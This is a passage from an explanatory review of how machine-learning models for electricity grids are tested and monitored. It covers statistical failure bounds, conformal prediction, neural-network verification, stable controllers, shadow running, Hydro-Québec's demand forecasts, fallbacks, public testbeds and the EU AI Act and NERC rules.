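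Cases that the solver cannot solve need the most care. The tester can start from a nearby solved case and gradually change it into the unsolved one, as in the margin calculation. If the solution disappears before then, the grid has probably reached a real limit, and the test should check whether the model gives a warning. If a solution exists all the way, the solver merely had a bad starting point. If the solver finds a solution but no generator settings satisfy every limit, the operator would have to cut customers off, and an overload there should not count as a surrogate error. Checking whether any settings satisfy every limit would also help with the 118-bus task, where lines overload in 3.5 per cent of ordinary half-hours even with every generator running.

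## What can be guaranteed by statistics or by proof?

A test covers only the cases that somebody ran, but statistics or proof can support claims about others. A statistical guarantee puts an upper bound on how often a model fails, provided new cases resemble the sampled ones. A proof covers every case in a stated range, provided its equations match the real grid. Weather, ageing equipment and outages can violate either condition.

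### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model passes all *n* independent test runs. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1 per cent. One failure in 3,000 runs raises it to about 0.16 per cent.

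A failure rate of 0.1 per cent still allows many failures if the model acts often. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so about 105 of them could fail. Supporting a rate of one failure a year would take about 315,000 runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent. If 3,000 test hours come from ten ice storms, the hours within each storm share the same weather and many of the same outages, so a model that copes with one hour will probably cope with the next. The evidence is then closer to ten runs than to 3,000, and ten runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

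The limit holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample. If 2 per cent of the sampled hours are harsh, 3,000 runs include 60 harsh ones, and the limit on the failure rate in harsh hours is 5 per cent. In a winter with 20 per cent harsh hours, failures in those hours alone could raise the overall failure rate to 1 per cent, ten times the original limit. Importance sampling still depends on the assumed mix.

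### Error margins from past residuals

Conformal prediction adds a margin to any forecast so that the resulting interval has a chosen coverage. The forecaster runs the model on days left out of its training and records the size of each error. With 99 such days and a target coverage of 90 per cent, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that is 0.8 GW, a forecast of 37.5 GW becomes an interval from 36.7 to 38.3 GW.

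The guarantee comes from ranking the forecast errors. If tomorrow is the same kind of day as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case the actual demand falls inside the interval. The argument works for any forecasting model, but a poor model gets wider intervals.

The argument fails after a shift because the new error is no longer equally likely to take each place. In the heating example, new heat pumps made the forecast 1.5 GW too low on every 0 °C day, so actual demand fell outside the 0.8 GW margin on all of those days.

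Even without a shift, the 90 per cent coverage is an average, and the misses can cluster at certain times. Abdullah and Faruk's conformal solar intervals for Bangladesh, for example, missed too often in the early morning.

### Adjusting the margin after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the margin as results come in. Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.10, and let $\alpha_t$ be the rate the method uses on day *t*. After each day it changes to

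$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the actual value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next interval, and a day inside the interval narrows it slightly.

The table follows a hypothetical cold spell with γ = 0.05. Of the 99 past errors, the 90th smallest is 0.80 GW, the 94th is 0.95 GW, the 98th is 1.40 GW and the largest is 1.60 GW.

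| Day | $\alpha_t$ | Margin (GW) | Forecast error (GW) | Inside? | Next $\alpha_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.80 | 0.5 | yes | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.80 | 1.5 | no | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.95 | 1.5 | no | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1.60 | 1.5 | yes | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 1.40 | 1.3 | yes | 0.025 |

The margin doubles within two misses. Recovery is slower because each day inside the interval raises $\alpha_t$ by only 0.005. After day 5, $\alpha_t$ takes another 15 days without a miss to return to 0.10, so the intervals stay too wide for two weeks after the cold ends.

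Adding up the updates over *T* days gives a limit on the number of misses:

$$\text{misses} \le \alpha T + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{min}}{\gamma}$$

When $\alpha_t$ is negative, the interval is infinitely wide and cannot miss, so with these settings $\alpha_t$ never falls below −0.045. The number of misses in a year is therefore at most 36.5 + 0.145/0.05 = 39.4, or 39 in whole numbers, however the weather or the customers change. This guarantee is stronger than that of ordinary conformal prediction because it needs no assumption about the data.

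The guarantee is much weaker over a short period. For a two-day storm, the same formula allows 3.1 misses, so the method can miss on both days and still satisfy the guarantee. An unlimited interval also counts as a success, although an operator can't use it to schedule reserves.

Two papers address how quickly the margins adjust. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) often calculates margins from only the most recent errors, so old mild days drop out. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a version that runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have recently worked best. Both methods still adjust in response to past errors.

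### Testing whether a stability limit still holds

An operator using a stability predictor wants to know whether the risk of instability is still acceptable after conditions change. *Learning to Test* treats this as a hypothesis test. An engineer chooses a limit, such as how far apart the generators' rotors may swing, and a tolerance *q*, such as 5 per cent of disturbances. The test raises an alarm if the evidence suggests that the probability *p* of breaking the limit now exceeds *q*.

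The direct check is to simulate a sample of new disturbances and count the failures, which the paper recommends when simulation is practical. Otherwise, it proposes a method that uses only the measurements taken just after each fault clears. In the paper's data from a 39-bus network, these are 50 numbers per case.

A neural network trained on old simulations compresses these 50 numbers into eight, keeping information about how the disturbance will develop. Stable cases form one cloud of points in the compressed data, $R_0$, and unstable cases form another, $R_1$. If both clouds stay where they are and only the share of unstable cases changes, the new cases follow the mixture

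$$Q = (1-p)\,R_0 + p\,R_1$$

The test measures how far this mixture is from a reference mixture in which the unstable share is *q*/2. That distance is

$$\left|\,p - \tfrac{q}{2}\right| \times D(R_0, R_1)$$

where $D(R_0,R_1)$ is the distance between the two clouds. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the reference share is 2.5 per cent, so any acceptable share is within 2.5 points of it. A share of 20 per cent is 17.5 points away, seven times as far. The alarm threshold also allows for chance differences between batches of cases.

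On the 39-bus data, the test raised a false alarm for 10 per cent of fully stable batches, the rate its designers had set. It missed 0.5 per cent of batches in which a fifth of the cases were unstable. A comparison method based on an ordinary classifier raised an alarm for every fully stable batch, probably because it reacts to any difference from the training data, which was less safe, with 5 per cent of cases unstable. A simpler version of the compression network did about as well as the full one, with 11 per cent false alarms and no misses.

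The experiment is an easier test than a real change in conditions. Only the share of unstable cases varied, and every batch reused the same 950 stable cases, so the stable cloud could not move. A new topology or a colder winter could move both clouds. In a simulated mechanical spring, where the researchers could check for such movement, one change in the applied force moved the unstable cloud by 9 to 20 times the largest acceptable distance. The early alarms came from this movement, not from a higher failure rate. If unstable cases drift towards the stable cloud, the test can miss them.

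The mathematical guarantee limits false alarms, but for missed dangers it ensures only that they become rarer as the batch grows. If the true share is 6 per cent and the tolerance 5 per cent, a batch of ordinary size may not reveal the difference. *Learning to Test* also proves that some assumption like the fixed clouds is necessary, because two systems can produce identical data under the old conditions and still be on opposite sides of the tolerance under the new ones.

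### Proving a limit for every load in a range

Formal verification uses the arithmetic inside a trained network to prove that its output obeys a limit for every input in a given range. This is possible because many networks consist of neurons that compute max(0, *z*), which makes the whole network a set of straight-line pieces joined together.

Take a network with one neuron that sets a generator's output from the load *x*, where 1 is the highest load:

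$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\; x-0.5) + 0.2$$

The network's output must not exceed 1.0. For loads up to 0.5 the neuron is off and the output is 0.2. Above 0.5 the output is 2*x* − 0.8, which reaches 1.0 at *x* = 0.9 and 1.2 at *x* = 1. These two cases cover every load from 0 to 1, so the network is provably safe for loads up to 0.9 and exceeds the limit by at most 0.2 above that. Twenty random test loads between 0 and 1 would have a 12 per cent chance of all falling below 0.9 and missing the violation.

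Checking cases one by one is impossible for larger networks. With 150 neurons, each on or off, there are $2^{150}$ patterns, more than a one followed by 45 zeros. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, which they describe as the first framework of this kind for power systems, gave each neuron a variable *r* that is either 0 or 1 and described its output *o* by four conditions:

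$$o \ge 0,\qquad o \ge z,\qquad o \le z_{max}\,r,\qquad o \le z - z_{min}(1-r)$$

Here $z_{min}$ and $z_{max}$ are the lowest and highest values that *z* can take, −0.5 and 0.5 in the example. When *r* is 0 the conditions force the output to zero, and when *r* is 1 they force it to equal *z*. An optimisation solver can then search for the worst input and discard groups of patterns that cannot produce a worse result than one it has already found.

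### A true proof about a wrong answer

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis first applied the method to networks of 150 neurons that labelled the state of a 9-bus grid as safe or unsafe under the N-1 criterion. Setting 80 per cent of a network's weights to zero lowered its test accuracy from 98.3 to 97.8 per cent and cut the average solving time from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds.

In one check, a solver started with every input at its minimum and calculated how far the inputs could rise before the simplified network's answer might change. It proved that the network answers "safe" for any rise of up to 32.7 per cent of each input's range. On the simulated grid, unsafe states began at 31.7 per cent. The proof about the network was correct, but the network wrongly classified some unsafe states between the two figures as safe.

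The range of inputs also has to be realistic. The solver found that the most wind power the networks would classify as safe was 97 to 99 per cent of the wind farm's capacity, but the true maximum was 92.5 per cent. Those results came from cases with almost no demand, which would have pushed another generator outside its limits. After the researchers required supply to match demand within that generator's limits, the results fell to 89 and 90 per cent.

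### What sampling missed

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, extended the method to surrogates for DC optimal power flow on networks of up to 300 buses. They trained and tested each surrogate on 100,000 solved cases, with every load between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. The average error in generator output was below 1 per cent. They then compared the worst violation in those 100,000 cases with the worst possible anywhere in that load range.

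The true worst case was on average 6.7 times as large as the worst sampled one. On the 118-bus network, the largest line overload in the samples was 15.6 MW, and the largest possible one was 511 MW. The solver solved these problems exactly, so the difference came from the sampling. A sample with few or no violations puts a bound on how often large violations occur, but not on their size. On the 57-bus network, the method proved that no load in the range could overload a line.

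The worst cases lay at the edges of the load range. Random sampling rarely finds these cases, because a draw of 99 loads almost never puts most of the loads at an extreme together. Some of them are unlikely in practice, so a proven worst case may overstate the danger.

The edge effect suggests training a model on a wider range than it will meet in use. For three of the networks, keeping the training range at 60 to 100 per cent but restricting the loads to between 68 and 92 per cent cut every proven worst case to less than a fifth of its original value.

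### Larger networks and looser bounds

Exact solving becomes too slow for large networks and for the full AC equations. Newer verifiers calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the output instead, and tighten it as far as time allows. Add a second neuron to the small example, identical to the first but subtracted from it:

$$g(x) = 2\max(0,\; x-0.5) - 2\max(0,\; x-0.5) + 0.2$$

The network's output is always 0.2. A fast verifier bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. Over loads from 0 to 1, the line above max(0, *x* − 0.5) is 0.5*x*, and a simple line below it is 0. Using the upper line for the neuron that adds and the lower line for the one that subtracts gives an upper bound of *x* + 0.2, which reaches 1.2 at the highest load. This exceeds the limit of 1.0, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the network is safe.

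The verifier can choose a better lower line, such as 0.5(*x* − 0.5), which reduces the bound to 0.7 and proves that the limit holds. It can also split the range at *x* = 0.5. Each neuron is then a straight line in each half, so the bound becomes exactly 0.2. The popular tool α,β-CROWN combines these steps and runs them on graphics processors. Its standard form does not include grid equations, but *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) describes how to add power balance and line limits to this kind of verifier.

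*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) verified surrogates for power grids of 57 to 793 buses. Each surrogate had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. Some were trained normally, and others had the guaranteed bound added to their training penalty. For the surrogates that predict every voltage on the grid, the table shows the largest violation of a generator's active-power limit, in multiples of the system's base power.

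| Buses | Neurons per layer | Ordinary training: worst of 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proven bound | Trained with bounds: worst of 5,000 tests | Trained with bounds: proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 100 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 150 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 250 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case is between the test result and the bound. For the ordinary 793-bus surrogate, the bound is about 5,000 times the test result and has no practical use. The verifier reached its time limit, which was 100 seconds on the two smaller networks and 300 seconds on the others. Training with the bound reduces the gap to a factor of 1.6 to 6, but does not reduce the violations in the tests.

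Operators can cap a generator's setting at its limit, so the bounds on voltages and line flows matter more. Training with bounds let Giraud and colleagues prove that the 57-bus surrogate never overloads a line. On the 793-bus network, the bound on voltage violations fell from 53 times the normal voltage to 0.35 times. They acknowledge that this may still be too high for operational use, since grids normally keep the voltage within a few per cent of its target.

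This kind of surrogate calculates flows directly from its predicted voltages, which makes the flows easy to verify, but the predicted state may not supply each customer's actual load. On the 793-bus network, the surrogate trained with bounds was off by about 15 per cent on average at individual loads, so the proven limits apply to a state that differs from the one the grid would reach. A surrogate that predicts only generator settings avoids this problem by running a power flow afterwards, but the verifier can't trace its bounds through that iterative calculation, so it can't verify the line flows.

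These proofs assume a fixed topology and loads between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal, so they do not cover a line outage or a record load. Each of the 186 single outages on the 118-bus network would need its own proof, and retraining the surrogate would invalidate every proof.

A repair step can guarantee feasible settings without any proof about the neural network. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes surrogates with built-in repair layers that do this. As with projection, the settings are feasible only for the limits and topology that the layer receives.

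### Controllers that are stable by design

A controller acts repeatedly, so it needs a guarantee about a whole sequence of actions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) verifies the stability of learned controllers after training. It notes that many earlier methods worked only for systems with a particular structure or scaled poorly. Another approach restricts the controller's structure so that training can produce only stable controllers.

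*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) does this for voltage. For a single bus, its model is

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - X\,u(v_t)$$

where *v* is the deviation from the target voltage, *u* is the correction and *X* is the effect of one unit of correction. The deviation shrinks at every step if the correction always has the same sign as the deviation and $X\,u(v)$ is always less than twice *v*. The square of the deviation then falls at each step. Engineers call a quantity that always falls in this way a Lyapunov function, and it serves as the proof that the system settles.

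In the earlier voltage example, the learned controller had a gain *k* with *kX* = 0.8, and a line trip that tripled *X* made it unstable. If the designer expects *X* to triple at most, capping *kX* at 0.6 on the intact grid keeps the controller stable. After the trip, *kX* is 1.8, and a 5 per cent deviation shrinks to −4, 3.2 and then −2.6 per cent in successive steps. The cap slows control on the intact grid, where the first step reduces a 5 per cent deviation to 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If a second line trips and *X* reaches four times its original value, *kX* is 2.4 and the deviations grow again.

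The correction can follow a curve instead of a straight line, as long as the curve passes through zero and never slopes downwards. A network can build such a curve by adding several max(0, *z*) pieces. For example, it can respond strongly to deviations up to 2 per cent and more gently beyond that. Training then chooses the best curve that meets these conditions. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) extends the idea to controllers that share measurements. It requires only that their combined response be increasing, which rules out fewer useful controllers.

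*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) uses a similar condition for frequency. Each controller's response must be zero when the frequency is normal and increase with the deviation, so it always acts against the disturbance. In simulations, the learned controllers performed better than the usual linear response, while controllers trained without the condition could become unstable. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies an increasing response to the deviation accumulated over time, which can return the frequency to normal as well as stop its fall.

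These guarantees depend on the grid model in the proof. The voltage proof uses a linear approximation of the grid, which becomes less accurate when voltages are far from normal or lines are heavily loaded. The frequency proof is local, so it covers a large set of starting states but not every possible disturbance.

The single-bus formula assumes that each correction takes full effect before the next measurement. If the controller instead acts on a measurement that is one step old, the deviation follows $v_{t+1} = v_t - kX\,v_{t-1}$, and the limit on *kX* falls from 2 to 1. With this delay, the capped controller is stable on the intact grid, where *kX* is 0.6, but not after the line trip, where *kX* is 1.8. *Closing the Loop* (2022) notes that controllers that are safe by design can be less efficient than unrestricted ones and cannot offer guarantees against every contingency.

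## What checks does a model pass before and after it goes into service?

A proof covers a trained model and a mathematical description of the grid, but not the device that runs the model, late measurements, or staff who may ignore the result. Utilities learn about these problems by running the model on real data before letting it affect grid operations. The table shows the usual stages, although not every project goes through all five.

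| Stage | Data the model receives | Effect of its output |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Recorded or simulated | Calculated afterwards |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Simulated in real time and sent to the actual device | Simulated |
| Shadow running | Live | None |
| Advice to an operator | Live | Real, if the operator agrees |
| Limited automatic action | Live | Real, within fixed limits |

### From offline tests to limited control

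Almost all the tests described so far were offline. These tests are cheap, and a tester can run the same ice storm a thousand times, but the data are complete and the model usually has all the time it needs to calculate.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the actual control device to a simulator that runs at the speed of the real grid. The simulator sends the device the voltages and currents it would measure, then calculates how the grid responds to the device's actions. This exposes delays like the one that halved the voltage controller's limit on *kX* in the previous section. A controller with a *kX* of 1.2 is stable without a delay, but if a slow device always acts on a measurement that is one step old, the voltage deviation goes from 5 per cent to 5, −1, −7, −5.8, 2.6 and 9.6 per cent in successive steps and never settles.

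Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, tests conventional controls in this way. According to Hydro-Québec's *Annual Review 2024*, engineers at its research centre connected a replica of the control system for a new power link to Maine to their HyperSim simulator in 2024. They then developed and tested corrections to install before the link's planned start in autumn 2025. The centre is also building an amplifier for tests at 25 kilovolts, to study how inverters affect the grid. Testing a real inverter could let engineers catch mistakes like those in the models of the Odessa solar plants. Everything outside the tested device is still simulated, so errors in the rest of the simulation remain.

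In shadow running, the model receives live data and staff record its output, but nobody acts on it. This shows how the model performs when a weather file arrives forty minutes late or a substation keeps sending yesterday's readings. It also limits the model to data available at the time. Offline tests may not do this, because archives often hold meter readings that the company corrected days later.

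Shadow running is a nearly complete test of a forecaster, because staff can compare each forecast with actual demand. It is a weaker test of a controller. For example, if a line is close to overloading at 14:00, the controller might choose to switch a substation while the operator reduces a generator's output instead. At 14:05 the controller receives the grid state produced by the operator's choice, so the shadow run doesn't show what switching the substation would have done.

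A shadow run must also last long enough to include hard conditions. If one winter in five brings a severe storm on average, a one-winter run has a 20 per cent chance of including one, and a five-winter run has a 67 per cent chance.

Having a model advise operators shows how they use it. Tjhay and colleagues describe how this would work for overloaded lines. A dispatcher, the operator who directs power flows, checks the grid every five minutes and ideally spots problems a few hours ahead. The model would recommend an action and give its predicted effect and a level of confidence. The dispatcher could accept it, ask for an explanation, or look for another action with conventional power flow tools. Dispatchers may begin to dismiss all of a model's alarms if only 7 per cent are real, as in the earlier stability example, and they may stop checking its advice if it is nearly always right.

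At the last stage, the model acts without approval but within limits that other equipment enforces, such as changing a battery's output by at most 5 MW. *Redefining load forecasting and management*, by Thomas, describes a similar trial that National Grid, a British network company, ran from 15 to 19 December 2025. Software from Emerald AI adjusted non-critical computing jobs in a data centre in response to grid conditions. National Grid planned to review the results before deciding on wider use. A five-day trial can reveal "snapback", a jump in demand when the delayed jobs all restart, but is unlikely to include a rare grid emergency.

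### Hydro-Québec's demand forecasts

Thomas reports that Hydro-Québec began in 2018 with a simple neural network that forecast demand at a single substation. The results compared so well with the existing forecasts that the utility started a research project, and after five years of research it put deep neural networks into production in October 2023. Verdict's copy of the article gives 2024 as the start of daily use. In a talk summarised by LF Energy (2024), which supports open-source energy software, Hydro-Québec's Stéphane Dellacherie said the forecasting software had been in development since 2019.

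The utility uses the networks for detailed forecasts up to 36 hours ahead and hourly forecasts 10 to 12 days ahead. It also makes hourly forecasts up to 42 days ahead, but these assume normal weather for the time of year, so they cannot predict a heatwave.

The neural networks are now the main model, and two older models still run beside them. The older models are formulas with dozens of functions and hundreds of parameters, which staff adjust regularly. When the old and new forecasts differ widely, a person decides what to do.

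Comparing forecasts from several models catches errors only when the models make different mistakes. Suppose staff review any gap above 1,000 MW. They would review forecasts of 20,000 MW and 18,500 MW. But if the winter weather forecast for Montreal is 5 °C too warm, all the models will forecast too little demand, and the gap between them will barely change. Dellacherie estimated the effect of one degree in Montreal at about 100 MW, so each forecast would be about 500 MW too low.

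The utility's main example is the heatwave of 22 May 2024, when demand did not fall as it normally does at that point. The older of the two legacy models forecast the usual fall, and an operator had to correct it by 1,500 MW, which by Dellacherie's figure is as large as the effect of a 15 °C change in Montreal. The neural networks correctly predicted no fall.

Thomas does not explain why the old model was wrong. The shape of Quebec's demand curve, which Dellacherie compares to a banana, might explain it. Demand falls as the weather warms and people turn off their heating, then rises again as they turn on air conditioning. A formula tuned to ordinary days in May could predict that heat lowers demand, while a network trained on July data may account for air conditioning.

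The case is useful evidence, but almost all of it comes from Hydro-Québec. The utility's *Annual Review 2024* confirms that its teams have used AI for several years to improve demand forecasts for energy trading and system control, but the paragraph on this gives no error figures and does not mention 22 May. *Adoption of AI for power systems at Hydro-Québec* (Nadeau, 2025), a summary of a talk by a speaker from the utility, describes such forecasting as mature enough for everyday operations.

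A compendium of digital energy projects from UNECE (2024), the UN's economic commission for Europe, which also covers North America, includes Quebec's forecasts but adds little independent evidence. Thomas names Sylvain Clermont as the case study's lead author, and a conference programme from AIEQ (2024), Quebec's electricity industry association, lists a Sylvain Clermont as a director at Hydro-Québec in the same month as the heatwave.

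The comparison is also incomplete, because only the older legacy model is said to have needed the correction, so the newer one may have done as well as the neural networks. It also covers a single day, 22 May, chosen after the event. Clermont told Thomas that both kinds of model are fairly accurate on a typical day and that the networks do better on unusual days. Testing that claim would require the errors of all three models on every unusual day, including days when the networks did worse.

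Hydro-Québec (2026) reported record demand of more than 38,000 MW during seven days in January 2026 that were on average 9 °C colder than normal. Dellacherie said that the networks had forecast the rise in demand during an earlier polar vortex, when temperatures fell to −40 °C, but the summary of his talk does not include the forecast errors for that event either.

He also said that the networks had cut human intervention in forecasting by 95 per cent. Fewer corrections suggest better forecasts, but staff also get less practice at spotting bad ones. Clermont expects the utility to drop the old models once it is confident in the new ones. That would save work, but staff would lose the comparison that now shows them which forecasts to review.

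### Monitoring a model in service

Monitoring starts with the inputs, because they can be checked before anyone knows whether the output was right. The simplest check compares each input with its range in the training data. In the heating example, the training data went no lower than −5 °C, so a temperature forecast of −15 °C would set off an alarm the day before the cold arrived.

Checking inputs one at a time misses unusual combinations, such as mismatched temperatures in two neighbouring towns. The Mahalanobis distance described earlier can catch these. If the two temperatures follow a bell curve, the distance exceeds 3 on about 1.1 per cent of evenings, or about one evening in a 90-day winter. An alarm at that level shows only that the conditions are rare, and the model may still be right.

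Input checks can miss concept drift, a change in how demand depends on the model's inputs. When households switched to heat pumps, demand at 0 °C changed, but the temperature itself was still within the usual range, so the change showed up only in the forecast errors. Operators therefore also track these errors, using drift detectors such as CUSUM or counting how often demand falls outside the prediction interval, though both methods react only after the model has begun to fail.

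A stability predictor is harder to monitor, because most of the disturbances it assesses never happen. In the earlier example, it returned "stable" 9,463 times in 10,000 checks, and one of those results was wrong. Simulating 100 of the "stable" cases at random would give about a 1 per cent chance of finding the mistake. Simulating the least certain cases first would improve the odds, unless the model had assigned high confidence to the wrong answer.

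For controllers, the aim is to raise an alarm before the grid fails. *AINETUS*, a presentation by project coordinator Bessa, lists this among the goals of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project whose partners include the French grid operator RTE and the Dutch and German operator TenneT. The project's open-source software, also called AINETUS, combines learned controllers with Grid2Op and a screen for control-room staff. Its alarm functions predict when a controller will fail and estimate how uncertain the controller's advice is.

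One way to build such an alarm is to run the controller through thousands of simulated days, label each moment by whether the grid failed within the next hour, and train a classifier to predict that label from the line loadings and forecasts. The warning has to come early enough for the dispatcher to act. Under the contest rules described earlier, an alarm triggered only by the overload leaves the dispatcher at most 15 minutes before the line disconnects. The classifier learns only from failures that the simulator can produce.

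Bessa's presentation gives no detection rates. The project planned to combine its components on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and to publish further versions until March 2027.

### When the fallback is weak

After an alarm, control passes to a fallback, which may be an older formula, a conventional solver or a person. The system needs a rule for when to return control to the learned model as well as a rule for when to take it away. If the model resumes as soon as one input looks normal, control can switch back and forth several times in an hour.

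The fallback has to work in the conditions that set off the alarm. Suppose a learned forecast is off by 2 per cent on ordinary days and 6 per cent on unfamiliar ones, while the old formula is off by 3 and 10 per cent. Switching to the formula on an unfamiliar day with 40 GW of demand would raise the error from 2.4 to 4 GW. If Hydro-Québec had automatically used its older model whenever the forecasts disagreed, it would have chosen the wrong forecast on 22 May. ERCOT's backup forecasting system during Winter Storm Elliott and the conventional solver behind the OPF surrogates on the 300-bus grid were also imperfect fallbacks.

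Dispatchers can also become overloaded. Suppose a controller makes 12 decisions an hour and a dispatcher needs ten minutes for each one it hands over. If it hands over 1 per cent of them, the dispatcher gets about one every eight hours. If it hands over half of them during a storm, the dispatcher gets six an hour and has no time for anything else while lines are tripping and crews are calling in.

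A tester can check for this before deployment by scoring both the model and the fallback on the extreme days when the alarm would have sounded. If the fallback does worse, the operator can keep the learned model running and hold more reserve. A weighted average of the two forecasts may also help when one is too high and the other too low, as it did during the French lockdown.

### Public testing programmes

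Most of these checks take place inside companies, which rarely publish the results. Several public programmes aim to provide shared tests.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, runs Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR). Huffman (2025) reports in *TAIGR* that many suppliers at its first workshop in 2025 acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of AI tools. The laboratory and its industry partners then started AMARANTH, a project funded by the US Department of Energy to study the safety and resilience of such tools. Their concerns include altered data and plausible but wrong recommendations.

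The laboratory's main advantage is a full-size test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts. Testers can see whether a real inverter on it shuts down during a short circuit, even if every simulation predicts that it will stay connected. But one site cannot reproduce a disturbance as widespread as the data-centre disconnections in Virginia, so the largest disturbances still require simulation.

TAIGR is voluntary, so suppliers with weak products can stay away. It follows the model of CyTRICS, an existing programme that tests industrial control equipment for security weaknesses. Huffman describes plans and facilities but reports no test results. In August 2025, TAIGR's working groups had not yet written the test procedures.

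Stormbreaker is a testbed for newer tools: large language models, which generate text, and agents built on them, which use software to carry out tasks in several steps. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed it with the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, which announced it in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). According to the announcement, ordinary benchmarks vary only the model, while an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it works on.

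Stormbreaker offers two kinds of test. In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one component, such as the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. For example, an agent that finds overloaded lines on one network could get the same task on another. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario harder until the agent fails, perhaps by removing power lines one after another.

Both test for distribution shift, but a limit holds only for the kind of difficulty the tester increased. An agent that copes with five lost lines at normal load might fail with two when the load is heavy. The announcement gives no results for any model. According to the announcement, operators can also use the testbed to learn how attackers might use such systems.

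The EU funds testing and experimentation facilities, where developers can try AI products in realistic conditions before selling them. AI-EFFECT is the facility for energy, and Bessa lists collaboration with it among the plans for AINETUS. If the facility published its test scenarios along with the scores, buyers could tell whether a product had passed under storm conditions or only in ordinary weather.

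### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. Broadly, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned relay that disconnects short circuits would probably qualify. A day-ahead demand forecast is harder to classify, because it is usually used to schedule power stations at low cost, but a bad one can contribute to a blackout.

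Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must assess them before sale, design them so that people can oversee them, and monitor them in service. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Backup plans are one way to achieve robustness. The article also requires protection against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

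These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists directly, including electricity supply, and the 2028 date applies to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

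The Act as adopted also exempts most systems already on the market until their developers significantly change the design. Routine retraining need not trigger a new assessment if the developer planned and documented it in the original one. It is less clear whether an emergency refit after a storm would require a new assessment.

The Act does not define an "appropriate" level of robustness or explain how to measure it. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes properties such as stability, which means that small changes in the input do not change the answer. But Tjhay and colleagues point out that it mainly suits classification and numerical prediction and sets no performance measures for these properties. The result can also depend on the choice of test. The controller that Tjhay and colleagues tested withstood random sensor faults but not a learned attack, and a supplier could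 choose to report only the first result.

In North America, NERC's reliability standards bind operators whatever tools they use. Transmission operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind each assessment. An operator that used a machine-learning surrogate for part of this work would have to choose its own accuracy criteria. NERC's white paper on machine learning in real-time operations is only advisory.

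Neither the AI Act nor these NERC standards set a minimum period of shadow running, list the weather conditions to test, or specify how accurate the fallback must be. An operator whose shadow run covered two mild winters would have to decide whether that was enough.
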